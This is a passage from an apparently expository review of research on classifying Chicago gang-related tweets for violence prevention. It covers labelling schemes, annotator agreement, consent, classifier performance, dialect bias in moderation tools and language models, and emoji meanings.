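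Stories disappear after a day, before most researchers could collect them. Short videos stay public longer, but the labelled datasets contain only text and still images, so a classifier trained on them has not learned from drill music videos or live streams.

Researchers discard more posts when they clean the data. Blandfort, Patton and colleagues (2018) collected the available tweets of 200 users for their study of images, *Multimodal Social Media Analysis for Gang Violence Prevention*. They removed all retweets, quote tweets and tweets without a picture, then kept at most 20 tweets per person so that the busiest users would not dominate. This left 1,851 tweets from 173 people. But the cap also breaks up conversations, so a reader can't follow an argument as it gets worse.

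### What the labels cover

The Columbia team began with 26 labels, including threats, grief, money and relationships. Two social-work students and a professor drew them up from a random sample of 50 tweets by Barnes and people in her network. The team then merged the labels into three: aggression, grief (later called "loss") and other. Chang and colleagues kept the merged labels because even three categories were difficult for software to tell apart. Frey and colleagues say that aggression and loss stayed separate because both may lead to violence offline.

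The papers define aggression differently. Chang and colleagues use the same broad category as the team's early software, which includes bragging and hypervigilance (being constantly on guard), so a teenager who writes that he is watching his back can receive the same label as the person he fears. Frey and colleagues list insults, threats, mentions of physical violence and a wish for retribution. Blandfort and colleagues use almost the same list and add a separate label for substance use, which covers drugs such as marijuana but not alcohol or cigarettes.

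Merging also hides whose intention a post expresses. In one tweet that Chang's team labelled as aggression, the writer says a friend is "thirsty", which here means eager to kill someone. The post matters to an outreach worker, but its writer has threatened nobody.

Nobody can use the merged labels to check how well a program detects threats. The set of 4,936 tweets contains 329 labelled as aggression. Suppose 33 of these were threats. A classifier that found every insult and boast but missed every threat would still have a recall of 90 percent for aggression. The social-work team coded insults, threats and the rest separately before merging them, so someone with the original codes could measure recall for threats alone. Without that measurement, a claim that software trained on these data detects threats has no support, even if the software finds aggression well.

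Some posts belong under two labels. Frey and colleagues give the example of a user who, in one tweet, boasts of "smoking" a rival he is said to have killed and mourns a friend shot by the police. Blandfort and colleagues let labellers tick both aggression and loss, but the three-way scheme allows only one label. If labellers choose aggression, a worker searching for grieving teenagers will not find this user.

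Fowler tried to separate serious posts from idle boasts by adding a credibility score from 0 to 10. A post earned points for features such as these:

- at least six retweets and likes in total (two points);
- a retweet within an hour;
- a hashtag, a web link or a mention of another user (one point each);
- one of about seventy "booster" words that earlier research had linked to credibility, including "fantastic" and "sobbed";
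- an author with more than 100 followers;
- a threat to a rival, or disrespect to a dead one (one point each).

Most of the points measure popularity and format. A well-liked joke with a link could outscore a blunt threat from someone with few followers.

Fowler also had arrest and conviction data for some users, and matched their Twitter names to their legal names to check whether they had committed a crime. Barnes's tweets received the maximum score of 10 because, Fowler writes, she had killed nine people. Earlier reports of her shootings rest on rumour, so the "credible" label for the best-known Twitter account in the field depends partly on the reputation she was trying to build.

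### Who does the labelling

Patton and McKeown's team described its first procedure in 2016 and called it the Digital Urban Violence Analysis Approach, or DUVAA. The team hired two young men from a violent Chicago neighbourhood to translate 800 tweets. For each one, they wrote down their first reaction, the tone and emotion, and what the words meant. The spreadsheet left out pictures, though it gave a link to each tweet. The social-work students learned the language from these translations and then reread the aggressive posts in six steps:

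1. Find the event that may have set off the exchange, such as a death or a dispute over territory.
2. Look at the author's profile for signs of where they live and who their friends are.
3. Examine the content, including names, gangs and hashtags.
4. Look for clues in replies, mentions, spelling and punctuation.
5. Judge the tone, and check for jokes, irony and rap lyrics.
6. Find the point at which ordinary talk turned aggressive.

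This takes a long time for a single tweet, but it guards against interpreting a threat without considering what came before it.

Frey and colleagues describe a later version with formerly gang-involved community experts, people who know the neighbourhood and interpret posts for the researchers. A violence-prevention organisation nominated two young men, one Black and one Latino, who had recently completed one of its programmes. Columbia hired them and gave them tablets. At first they left out the most useful information because they didn't see their knowledge as expertise and couldn't tell which parts of it an outsider lacked. The team solved this by having them work through tweets beside people who knew nothing about gangs in Chicago. The two men then interpreted 185 tweets and later settled disputes between student labellers.

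The experts caught mistakes that a dictionary would not have prevented. One tweet seemed to deny involvement in a killing, and an outsider could easily have thought it referred to a real death. The experts recognised it as a lyric by the Chicago rapper Lil Durk. Frey and his co-authors say that many of their labels would have been wrong without this knowledge.

The students used a method called Contextual Analysis of Social Media (CASM). A student first writes down what a post seems to mean without context, to record any assumptions. The student then looks up unfamiliar words, examines the author, the author's network, any event behind the post and the replies to it, and compares the resulting interpretation with the first. Each student labelled 100 tweets a week. Two students read each tweet, and an expert settled their disagreements. According to All Tech Is Human's *Mitigating AI Harms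 on Marginalized Populations*, researchers using CASM are also meant to consider whether an angry post expresses grief, an idea that came from young people of colour on the project.

### How far labellers agree

Researchers usually measure agreement with kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree every time:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

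Correcting for chance agreement matters when a label is rare. *Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations* (Patton, Blandfort and colleagues, 2019) compared how two trained social-work students and two Chicago community experts labeled the 1,851 tweets with images. The students agreed on whether a tweet was aggressive 94.3 percent of the time. But one had labeled 2.9 percent of the tweets aggressive and the other 4.8 percent, so they would have agreed on about 92.6 percent by chance. Kappa is therefore only about 0.23, and only about one tweet in a hundred was labeled aggressive by both students.

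| Tweets | Labellers | Agreement on aggression | Agreement on loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 800, around two deaths in 2014 | Two social-work students | 0.62 (all three labels together) | (same figure) |
| 3,000, in Chang and colleagues | Two annotators per tweet | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| 1,851 with images | Two social-work students | 0.23 | 0.82 |
| The same 1,851 | Two community experts | 0.54 | 0.66 |
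| 626, in Fowler | Two community experts | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| 1,226 (including the 626), in Fowler | The same two | 0.64 | 0.71 |

(The figures for the 1,851 tweets are Spearman correlations, which for yes-or-no labels come out close to kappa. The other figures are kappas.)

The agreement score of 0.94 is unusually high. Much of that agreement may come from annotators training together and correcting one another's habits, but students trained in the same lab reached only 0.23 on tweets with pictures. Agreement also doesn't show that a reading is correct, because two outsiders can misread a post in the same way.

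Fowler's improvement in agreement between labellers, from 0.57 to 0.64, is probably smaller than it seems. The first 626 tweets contained 190 that counted as aggressive, and the full set of 1,226 contained 211. Either the added tweets included almost no aggression, which makes agreement easy, or the labellers withdrew many of their first labels when they reviewed their disagreements. Neither would mean they had become better at recognising aggression.

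People from Chicago also find far more aggression than students do. The two community experts marked 13.4 and 20.3 percent of the image tweets as aggressive, several times the students' rates. Fowler's community experts marked about 17 percent of a different sample, while Chang's team, mostly social-work researchers labelling the posts, marked under 7 percent. Rates from different samples aren't directly comparable, but the measured rate of aggression does depend on who labels the posts.

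A post's label also depends on how researchers combine the labellers' answers. Of the 1,851 image tweets, Blandfort and colleagues counted 457 that at least one labeller had called aggressive but only 185 by majority vote. For loss the two counts were closer, at 397 and 308. The researchers trained their software on the larger set, reasoning that the software would only filter posts for a social worker and that a majority vote might discard important ones. This is sensible for a filter, but it means that more than half of the "aggressive" examples the software learned from were posts that most labellers had not called aggressive.

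### Why labellers disagree

The researchers went through about a tenth of the disputed image tweets with the community experts. The most common cause of disagreement was that the experts knew the person in the picture, such as their reputation, their gang, and whether they had been killed or jailed. The experts identified some hand-drawn faces as local rappers who had all been killed. They recognised a handmade card as a kind that people send from prison, which pointed to loss. They also recognised a house with a queue outside as a place that sold drugs.

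Hand signs caused many of the other disputes. Holding a gang's sign upwards shows support for the gang, and holding it downwards is an insult. The students and experts disagreed about aggression in 42 percent of the 572 tweets with hand gestures, compared with 19 percent overall. The students did not disagree with each other any more than usual over hand gestures, because neither saw that the signs mattered, so adding more students would not have revealed the problem.

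Local knowledge could also make a post seem less hostile. The students took a raised middle finger as disrespectful, but the experts thought it was neutral. In one of the programs trained on these tweets, however, the emoji of the same gesture became the strongest sign of aggression. The students also disagreed with each other about aggression in over a third of the 164 tweets that showed a handgun.

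Patton and colleagues suggest that the stakes also affected the labels. If a community expert overlooks a real threat, someone they know could die, so they may label posts as threats more readily. The students may have been reluctant to do so for fear of reinforcing a stereotype of young Black people. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers did not test either. The experts also finished the whole set in about 48 hours and admitted sometimes ticking the wrong box.

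The community experts are surely right about what a hand sign means, but their judgments of danger are untested, because nobody checked whether the tweets they marked came before any violence. The two experts disagreed on 13 percent of the tweets. Frey and colleagues conclude that a post may have no single right meaning, and that each expert interprets it through his own history with local gangs. Two experts are too few to show how much interpretations vary within a neighbourhood.

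A classifier can't learn some of this knowledge. If an expert labels a photograph as loss because he recognises a man who has died, a program given only the photograph can't learn the reason. But a program can learn which posts need an expert. After training on only 50 tweets, a simple model that used a list of the objects in each picture predicted disagreement between students and experts much better than chance. A project with little money could use such a model to send the pictures likely to be disputed to local people first.

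### Consent, anonymity and who gets the data

The people who wrote these tweets did not agree to having them used in research. The Columbia team asked for consent, but nobody replied. The university's ethics board had exempted the research from its usual review because the posts were public, and Fowler's university did the same. But young people who post for their friends and rivals probably do not expect a research team to store and label what they wrote.

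The team also removed names, encrypted the data and reworded the tweets they printed so that nobody could find the originals with a search engine. Barnes's tweets appear under her own name because she is dead. The team excluded anyone whose account was private or became private during the study. The experts could recognise faces, so rewording does not hide a person from a labeller who grew up on the same streets.

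The team also restricted access to the data. Blandfort and colleagues released only numerical features of the text and images. Chang and colleagues offered tweet IDs to researchers who signed an agreement on ethics and intended use. Frey and colleagues chose to share their data and methods with community organisations but not the police, because police monitoring already affects people of colour most. They also expected outreach groups to stop working with them if residents learned that a conversation could lead to an arrest. In *Meet Them Where They Are*, Patton, Mathiyazhagan and Landau (2021) warn that AI systems which misread young people's posts as violent can put those young people on a path to prison.

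These limits prevent outsiders from rereading the posts and judging the labels for themselves, which is the check most needed in this field, given how much labellers disagree. The limits also didn't fully control how the data was used later. Fowler's dissertation, built on the Columbia tweet IDs, proposes alerts for police officers as well as community workers, a use that Frey and his co-authors had ruled out for their own data.

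Patton's later projects ask for consent in person. All Tech Is Human reports that his colleagues visit the communities they study to get permission and hear what people think of the work. This treats young people more fairly, but it changes who ends up in the data. People in the middle of a feud are probably among the least likely to let a researcher read their posts, but an early-warning system would most need to learn from those posts.

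## Classifying the text of posts

Once people have labelled a few hundred or a few thousand posts, a team can train a classifier to apply the same labels to unread posts. The Columbia researchers and their colleagues did this twice with Chicago tweets. In 2016 they relied largely on translations and word scores prepared by hand, and in 2018 on a neural network, a program that learns from examples which features of a text matter. Software in 2026 handles language far better than either system did, but most of the evidence on how software misinterprets this community's posts still comes from those two systems.

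### A phrasebook and a linear classifier

In *Automatically Processing Tweets from Gang-Involved Youth*, Blevins, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2016) used 820 tweets by Gakirah Barnes and people she wrote to. They trained their system on 616, tuned it on 102 and tested it on another 102.

Many text-analysis programs begin with a tagger, which labels each word as a noun, verb or other part of speech, and the language of these tweets made that step difficult. A standard tagger trained on news articles labeled only 34.8 percent of the words in the tuning tweets correctly. A tagger built for Twitter got 81.5 percent right, compared with 91.5 percent on ordinary tweets. The team then trained a new tagger on its own hand-labeled tweets and about 1,800 general tweets, which raised accuracy on the tuning tweets to 89.8 percent. The new tagger's accuracy was 81.5 percent on the test tweets, which a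 different person had labeled. The human labelers also disagreed with each other. For example, one labeled "stony spot" as an ordinary phrase and the other as the name of a place, a difference that would matter to an outreach worker.

Vocabulary was harder, because the team wanted to score the emotion in each tweet using the Dictionary of Affect in Language, and most of the slang was missing from it. The dictionary rates over 8,000 English words for pleasantness, intensity and how easily one can picture them. The researchers rewrote about 400 of the tweets in standard English and used translation software to work out which words in each pair corresponded. This gave them a small phrasebook, so they could look up the emotion of a slang word through its translation. The phrasebook covered 43.6 percent of the non-standard words and translated 83.2 percent of those correctly, so the system had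 a correct meaning for only about 36 percent of all non-standard words. The online dictionary Wiktionary covered slightly more (47.7 percent) but was right less than half the time.

The classifier was a linear support vector machine. It gives every feature of a tweet a weight for or against a label, adds up the weights, and applies the label if the total passes a threshold. The features were words, pairs of words, the tagger's output and the emotion scores.

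Researchers usually sum up such a system with F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 runs from 0 to 100 when written as a percentage, and a system needs both good precision and good recall to score well. A classifier that decided in one step whether a tweet was aggressive reached an F1 of 56.0, compared with 48.6 using single words alone. The team then tried two steps. One program separated tweets about aggression or loss from all the others, and a second picked out the aggressive tweets, or the grieving ones, from that group. They reported an F1 of 62.3 for aggression and 63.6 for loss (the paper's introduction swaps these two figures), with recall above 92 percent for both. They valued the high recall most, because it meant that a worker would see nearly every tweet that might lead to violence.

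Those recall figures can't be right for the test set as a whole. The first program let through only 80 percent of the aggressive and grieving tweets, so the next program could not find the rest. The published percentages fit exactly if the team calculated recall only over the tweets that passed the first step. If so, the system found 24 of the 35 aggressive tweets in the test set, a recall of 69 percent, and its F1 for aggression was about 56, no better than the one-step version. For loss it found 14 of 16, and its F1 of about 62 would still be an improvement.

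The phrasebook worked poorly on new posts because it held only words from those 400 or so translated tweets. When Chang and colleagues retrained the same classifier on their larger set of 4,936 tweets, they had no new translations, so unfamiliar nicknames, abbreviations and spellings had no emotion score. The classifier's F1 for aggression fell to 33.7. The lower share of aggressive tweets probably contributed too, since precision usually drops when the target class is rarer. Only 7 percent of the larger set was aggressive, compared with about a third of the 2016 test tweets.

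In the undergraduate thesis *Natural Language Processing Applications for Prediction of Violence in Gang-Related Social Media* (2017), Terra Blevins calls the first system a case study of one person's language. The thesis also describes an attempt to expand the labelled data with 1.6 million unlabelled tweets from the wider network. The program gave each tweet a provisional label based on a few indicative words, kept the tweets for which the classifier predicted the same label, and retrained the classifier on them. On 47 tweets by Barnes's main contacts, the F1 score for aggression rose from 64.7 to 69.2 at best, while results for loss were slightly worse. With so few tweets, one or two posts could account for the difference.

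A more useful part of the thesis was a program that listed the features behind each of the classifier's decisions. When the classifier wrongly marked one tweet as aggression, the word "gang" had counted most. People in this network talk about their gangs all the time, often with no hostility, so the classifier had learned to treat an everyday word as a sign of aggression. The social workers thought that outreach staff would find the explanations confusing, partly because the classifier's way of deciding was so unlike their own, which was to read a whole exchange and seldom rely on one word.

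### Learning the words from the community's own posts

Chang and colleagues replaced the phrasebook with methods that learn from about a million unlabelled tweets, so nobody had to translate anything. The system has four parts.

**Word representations.** The program Word2Vec is trained on the tweets to predict each word from up to five words on either side. It represents each word as a list of 300 numbers, and words used in similar contexts get similar lists. A slang term's list therefore resembles those of other words used the same way, even if no dictionary includes the term. The training excludes words that appear fewer than five times.

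The source of the text mattered most for aggression. Representations learned from tweets by the network of users being studied gave an F1 of 37.9, against 31.3 for the South Side tweets, 29.3 for a start from random numbers and 27.3 for general African American English. Over all three labels, neither outside collection beat the random start. All three collections held about a million tweets, so the amount of text doesn't explain the result. A random start can still work because the classifier adjusts the numbers while it trains on the roughly 3,200 labelled tweets. Outside text helps only if its words mean the same thing as in the labelled tweets. Most people who tweet in African American English, or from the South Side, are not talking about these feuds, and they usually use "smoking" in its ordinary sense. They also have no reason to mention the nicknames and dead friends that fill the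 labelled tweets. Chang and colleagues conclude that this community's language is more specific than African American English in general, though some of what the system learned may be specific to one circle of acquaintances.

**A word list for aggression and loss.** The annotators listed the words they most associated with aggression (29 words, including "opps", meaning rivals, "glock" and "snitch") and with loss (40 words, including "rip", "longlive" and "funeral"). The program then linked words that occur in similar contexts into a large network and simulated random walks through it from these seed words. A word that the walks from the aggression seeds reach often gets a high aggression score, and likewise for loss. Every word in the million tweets could get both scores, including slang that the annotators had not thought of.

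The seed words alone would make a poor detector. In *Understanding Lexical Biases when Identifying Gang-related Social Media Communications*, Murthy, Caramanis and Rudra (2023) searched about 48,000 random Chicago tweets for these words to find tweets from people close to gang violence. Depending on the test, only 3 to 17 percent of the matching tweets came from such people, and the search missed more than half of the tweets it should have found. The list includes common words such as "play", "day", "man" and "home", and it puts "blood" and "hitta" under both aggression and loss.

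To classify a tweet, the system also uses its author's recent posts in two ways. It averages the word representations of the author's tweets from the last 90 days to capture what the person has been talking about. Recent tweets get more weight, so a tweet from about 22 days ago counts half as much as one from today, and one from 90 days ago counts a sixteenth as much. The system also adds up the aggression and loss scores from the last two days, including scores for the author's tweets that others had retweeted, as a rough measure of mood. The researchers tried windows from two days to three months for both, and 90 days and two days worked best. The two-day window fits the earlier finding that aggression tends to follow grief within a couple of days.

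If the tweet mentions or retweets someone, the system adds an average of everything the two have posted involving each other. As the paper describes it, that average includes exchanges from after the tweet. A live system would not have those, so the method may perform slightly better in the paper's tests than it would in use.

The neural network scans the tweet one word and two words at a time and keeps the strongest response to each pattern it has learned. It joins these responses to the context information and outputs a probability. One copy of the network identifies aggressive tweets, and another identifies which of the remaining tweets express loss. The rest count as "other".

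The table gives the main results, as percentages. "No context" means the neural network with the community's word representations but without the author's history.

| System | Aggression: precision | Aggression: recall | Aggression: F1 | Loss: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 classifier, retrained | 36.4 | 31.3 | 33.7 | 71.2 |
| 2016-style classifier with the new word resources and context | 35.0 | 43.7 | 38.8 | 71.2 |
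| Neural network, no context | 35.7 | 41.1 | 38.2 | 74.3 |
| Neural network with context | 38.3 | 46.4 | 42.0 | 75.9 |

The best system would have found about 153 of the 329 aggressive tweets and wrongly flagged roughly 250 others. It did much better on tweets about loss. Mourning has a stock of fixed phrases, while the aggression label covers boasts, insults, threats and wariness, which have few words in common. The system also had less than half as many examples of aggression to learn from as it had of loss.

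Nearly all the improvement in detecting aggression was in recall. Precision barely changed between 2016 and 2018, so a worker reading the alerts would have seen almost the same proportion of false alarms. Context added 3.8 points to the network's F1. Chang and colleagues report that this gain was statistically significant, but they counted each tweet four times by pooling four rounds of testing on the same tweets, which probably makes the gain look more certain than it was. They also shuffled the tweets before splitting them into training and test sets, so the system was tested on posts by people whose other posts it had trained on, some perhaps from the same day.

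Murthy and colleagues tested their classifier on people whose tweets were not in its training data. It found 32 percent of the relevant tweets, compared with 42 percent when the training data included other tweets by the same people. When they trained it on the circle around Barnes and tested it on the circle around Lamanta Reese, another Chicago teenager who died in gang violence, and then did the reverse, it found 20 percent. Their target was different from Chang's, but a classifier that learns one group's vocabulary is likely to lose much of its recall on another group.

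### What the classifiers got wrong

Chang and colleagues print five example tweets and discuss which versions of their system read them correctly. (Some of the tweet numbers in their discussion don't match the printed list, but the descriptions make clear which tweet is meant.)

In one tweet, a user says he is very high and "smokin" on DMoney, a dead member of a rival gang. The annotators recognised the mockery and marked the tweet as aggression. The network with context classified it correctly, but the network without context did not. The researchers say that reading the tweet correctly depends on knowing who DMoney was. Their system has no record of who has died. Its only context is what the user had been posting about over the previous weeks, so it may have recognised a run of hostile tweets without any knowledge of DMoney. That could fail for a user who had posted nothing hostile until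 that day.

The version of the classifier that used word representations from general Twitter missed the tweet about the friend who is "thirsty" to kill someone, because "thirsty" mostly has nothing to do with violence there. The version trained on the community's own tweets identified it, although the community also often uses "thirsty" for urges unrelated to violence.

A third tweet mourns a friend named Ty, and its writer swears repeatedly about people he no longer trusts. The older linear classifier marked it as aggression. The best network correctly chose loss, but the researchers note that this kind of anger was a recurring cause of mistakes. Mistaking grief for aggression is one of the worst errors such a system can make, because it reports a grieving person as a danger, perhaps when a visit from an outreach worker would help him most. The network could not correctly classify another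 grieving tweet, by someone who had just seen Barnes's death on the news, until it had context.

No version of the system recognised the hashtag #FreeDaDommmmm, which calls for the release of a jailed friend and which the annotators labelled as loss. The system treats each word as a unit, so it handles a hashtag with run-together words and a stretched ending as a single rare string, even though "free" was one of the 40 seed words for loss. Processing text letter by letter might have helped here, but it lowered the overall score by 1.6 points when Chang and colleagues tried it. Current language models break unfamiliar strings into smaller pieces and would probably find the "free".

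Five tweets chosen by the developers can't show how common each kind of error is, but the errors need different fixes. Better word representations fixed the error on "thirsty", and splitting up words would fix the one on the hashtag. Classifying the DMoney tweet correctly requires a fact about a particular person that may not be in the text.

### Dialect bias

Chang's system was trained on posts from the same group of people whose posts it was meant to classify. Platforms and companies that scan posts mostly use general detectors of hate speech or "toxicity", which have a record of labeling African American English as hostile.

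*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) summarises research showing that classifiers of offensive language are biased against African American English. In 2019, Maarten Sap and colleagues found that widely used training sets linked features of the dialect with the toxic label, and that models trained on them were up to twice as likely to call tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets. Part of the problem was the labelling, since annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when told its probable dialect. The same year, Thomas Davidson and colleagues found the bias in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets. Sap's group later found that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate the dialect as toxic.

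Classifiers built for gang-related posts can also rely on dialect. Murthy and colleagues trained one to tell tweets by people close to gang violence from random Chicago tweets, and the words it relied on most were unusually common in a separate collection of African American English. A classifier can do well on that task partly by recognising a dialect, and it would then flag many people who have nothing to do with gangs. Chang and colleagues avoided this problem in training, perhaps unintentionally, because their "other" tweets came from the same people as the aggressive ones. If everyone in the training set writes in the same dialect, dialect can't distinguish one label from another. Nobody has reported how their system classifies posts by Black teenagers outside the network.

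Later models have the same bias. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) tested a widely used toxicity model and found that it scored African American English 1.8 times as toxic as standard English on average. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) audited five commercial moderation services with more than five million queries and found that they often relied on words for groups, such as "black", to predict hate speech. The services also flagged too many harmless posts about Black people and too many reclaimed slurs.

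Large language models appear to have a similar problem, although they were trained on far more text. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) gave 19 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same messages in standard English and in African American English and asked yes-or-no questions about each. All 19 were more likely to call the African American English version angry, by about 15 percentage points on average, and 18 were more likely to call it toxic, by about 9 points. The gap for anger was statistically significant in nine models.

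The 20 messages in this part of the test expressed confrontation or frustration, so they resemble an online quarrel more than most test material does. But they were not threats, and Törnberg made the dialect versions by applying a list of grammatical features, such as "ain't" and the habitual "be", to standard sentences. Real posts also contain slang and nonstandard spelling, and some earlier studies suggest that such artificial versions understate the effect of dialect.

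*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) used real tweets instead. A language model translated 17,479 tweets in the dialect into standard English, and six openly available models then labeled each original and translation as positive, negative or neutral. The two labels differed for 15 to 53 percent of the pairs, depending on the model. Some of the differences must be due to the translation, and a changed label is not necessarily a more hostile one. Still, a model is unreliable for judging whether a writer is angry or sad if its label for a message's mood changes with the dialect alone.

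The same researchers found that grammar, especially double negatives such as "ain't nobody", triggered the strongest preference for standard English. Teaching the program every slang word would therefore not remove the trigger. They had some success with adjusting the model's internal activity while it runs, which needs no retraining. This made the models more willing to continue a text in the writer's own dialect, and worked about twice as well as the best alternative they tried. These results don't show whether it would also reduce false readings of anger.

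The n-word is especially hard to classify because it is common in ordinary talk in the Chicago tweets, including the one mourning Ty. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested whether four general language models and four moderation systems could tell friendly from derogatory uses of slurs that the targeted groups also use among themselves. For the n-word, nearly every system agreed with the majority of Black annotators less often than chance. WildGuard, a moderation system designed for requests to chatbots rather than social-media posts, flagged every friendly use of all three slurs tested. Adding definitions of friendly and derogatory use to the instructions raised several systems' scores, but ShieldGemma's rose mainly because it judged every post, including hateful ones, less likely to be harmful.

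Part of the poor agreement comes from the annotations, which are from an earlier study, *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026). Its six annotators belonged to the community but hardly agreed with one another about the n-word posts (0.06 on a scale like kappa's), so there was no consensus for a model to match. The researchers had also recruited people through professional networks in AI, who may hear the word differently from a teenager in Woodlawn. A violence-prevention tool should therefore give the word almost no weight by itself.

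The harm from dialect bias depends on whose posts a system scans. If an outreach group scans only the accounts of one neighbourhood, nearly every post is in the same dialect, and a higher threshold could cancel a uniform increase in the scores. But if the increase depends on grammar, it isn't uniform, and someone who writes "ain't nobody" gets a higher score than a friend who doesn't. A school district or city that scans everyone with one threshold will send more false alerts about Black students than about white students who express the same thing.

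### Language models as threat detectors

Detecting threats, as distinct from aggression in the broad sense used in the Chicago research, has become easier to study since 2025, though not with this community's posts. In *Large Language Models for Detection of Life-Threatening Texts*, Nguyen, Wilson and Dalins (2025) collected 915 threatening texts and mixed them with 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 harmless ones. They further trained three small open models with 7 billion parameters each (Gemma, Mistral and Llama 2) on the task. To save computation, they kept the original parameters fixed and trained only a small set of added ones.

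With 5,000 harmless texts from one source, the best language model reached an F1 of 83.8 for threats, compared with 59.4 for the best older method and 56.0 for simple word counting. With harmless texts from another source, the language models reached 89.8 and word counting 72.4. These language models were modest even when the study appeared, and the leading models of late 2026 are far stronger, so the 2018 score of 42 doesn't show what software could do now.

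The test was easier than the Chicago task in that it left out most of the insults and abuse that stop short of a threat, because Nguyen and colleagues drew their harmless texts from posts that earlier annotators had classed as not hateful. In a feud, the hard part is telling a threat from a taunt, a boast or a lyric, and a model could score 90 in this study without being able to do that. About two thirds of the threats came from a hate speech dataset built to train detectors, and they are probably more explicit than "smokin" on a dead man's name.

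Chen, Beland and colleagues (2025) put together the largest new collection of real posts in *Cross-Platform Violence Detection on Social Media*. They labelled 30,000 posts, about 10,000 each from political forums on Reddit, the right-wing network Parler and a forum for "incels", men who call themselves involuntarily celibate. Three people read every post, and it counted as violent if at least two thought so. Their definition was much narrower than the Chicago label. A post had to threaten or use force in a way likely to cause harm, so insults and news reports of violence did not count. "I am going to kill you" did count, even from someone on the other side of the world, because the threat itself can do psychological harm. A post could therefore be labelled violent whether or not the person meant the threat.

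Only 243 of the 30,000 posts (0.8 percent) met the definition. Parler had the highest share (1.6 percent) and Reddit, which removes such posts, the lowest (0.1 percent). The readers found even this narrower question difficult to judge, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.48. They differed over implied threats, jokes and statements of the form "if this happens, people should do that".

Chen and colleagues used the violent posts and an equal number of others to train naive Bayes, a decades-old method that counts words and ignores their order, rather than a language model. It classified 73.6 percent of posts correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing. When they trained it on their own posts and tested it on an older set of threats from YouTube comments, accuracy was 72.3 percent. Training on the YouTube set and testing on their own posts gave 68.0 percent. They conclude that the language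 of violence is similar enough across platforms for smaller sites to use existing data instead of collecting their own.

That may be true for explicit threats, but it seems at odds with the Chicago result, where text from the same city and dialect didn't help. Both findings could hold if plain threats share words everywhere and coded ones don't. Chen and colleagues' classifiers made errors that fit this explanation, often missing euphemisms, coded language and references that only members of a culture would catch. These are difficult but marginal cases in political forums, whereas they are a large part of the problem in Chicago feuds.

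No published study appears to have tested a large language model on the Chicago tweets, or on any other labelled posts by gang-involved young people. Such a model would probably score well above the older systems, because much drill slang has spread across the internet through music, and a developer could give the model the whole exchange, the author's recent posts and a local worker's notes on who has died and who is feuding with whom. That would be closer to how the social workers read posts than anything the 2018 system could do. But the dialect studies suggest that the same model would classify some posts as angry when they are not, and existing work doesn't show which effect would be larger.

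A first test would take little work, because the 820 tweets by Barnes and her contacts are in a public archive with their labels. The results would be easy to misread, though, because papers have printed and explained some of these tweets since 2016, and a current model's training data may include them with the right answers. A fair test needs recent posts that are not in the training data, labelled by people who know the neighbourhood, with threats marked separately from boasts and insults. It should also include standard English versions of the same posts, so that researchers can see how often the dialect alone changes the model's answer.

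## Reading images and emoji

Some hostile posts contain almost no text that a classifier can use. A young man can post a photograph of himself with a gun and no caption, or begin a sentence in words and finish it in emoji. In the tweet about the "thirsty" friend, which Chang and colleagues print, emoji replace most of the words for what the friend wants to do. Someone reading only the words would learn just that he wants something badly.

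### Emoji as words

Text software treats an emoji as another word. Chang and colleagues made every emoji a separate token, the unit their program processes, even when several appeared without spaces between them. They removed modifiers for details such as skin colour so that variants of the same emoji would count together. They then gave each emoji its own list of 300 numbers, as they did for slang terms.

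Learning an emoji's numbers from the words posted with it works well for coded meanings, because an emoji that people post beside insults to rivals gets numbers like those of hostile words, whatever the picture shows. The method works less well for an emoji with several meanings, because the program stores only one list of numbers for each emoji. The devil face sometimes accompanies a threat and sometimes plain anger, which is common in mourning. Chang and colleagues mention this emoji when explaining why the older linear classifier misclassified the tweet mourning Ty as aggression.

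The fuel pump emoji has at least two coded meanings. *Finding Street Gang Members on Twitter* (Balasuriya et al., 2016) reports that gang members' profiles used it more than any other emoji, often in tweets about selling or smoking marijuana. WSOC-TV, a television station in Charlotte, North Carolina, reports that it means "gang" and that some users make this clearer by adding emoji for the letters A and NG. The pump presumably supplies the G, from "gas". *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026), which classifies the ways people disguise sensitive words, distinguishes emoji that stand for a thing from emoji that replace letters inside a word. *Interpreting and Translating Emojis*, a guide for school threat-assessment teams from the training company Safer Schools Together, says that emoji can point to drug dealing or to gang involvement. A school that knew only the "gang" meaning could mistake a student's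 joke about marijuana for a gang tie.

Emoji are sometimes clearer in combination. According to WSOC-TV, a running man followed by scissors is a threat to stab someone. Balasuriya's team found that 32.25 percent of the gang profiles had put the police officer next to the pistol, compared with 1.14 percent of other profiles. For the pistol with the "hundred points" emoji, the figures were 53 and 1.71 percent. These differences are large, but they concern how people present themselves over months or years of tweeting. A combination that a third of gang profiles have used at some time can't single out the few people who are about to shoot someone.

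Blandfort and colleagues examined which text features counted most towards aggression in tweets with pictures. The top five were the middle-finger emoji, the syringe emoji, "opps", "pipe" and "2017". The year probably ranked high because the team collected the tweets in February 2017. The middle finger's high rank is odd because the community experts considered that gesture neutral in photographs. Perhaps one student's vote was enough to label such a tweet aggressive, or perhaps the emoji tended to appear in tweets that the experts found hostile for other reasons. A classifier using only these words and emoji did little better than chance on aggression, so its weights are weak evidence of what any emoji means.

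Software can pick up some emoji codes without a dictionary. *Language Models for Adult Service Website Text Analysis* (2025) describes a model trained on the text of adult-service adverts. The model placed many emoji reportedly linked to drugs and dealing close together, including the crystal ball, for methamphetamine, and the money bag, for a large batch. This closeness shows only that the emoji appear in similar adverts, so a person still has to work out what they mean.

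Large language models interpret each emoji using the surrounding text, which should help with the devil face. *EMODIS* (Huang, Yu and Yi, 2025) tested this with ambiguous sentences containing an emoji, each paired with two contexts that led to different readings. The strongest models often failed to tell the readings apart when the clue in the context was subtle. An equivalent test for Chicago might put the devil face after news of a funeral and after a rival's insult, although the text of real posts often contains no such clue.

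### Nine objects in 1,851 photographs
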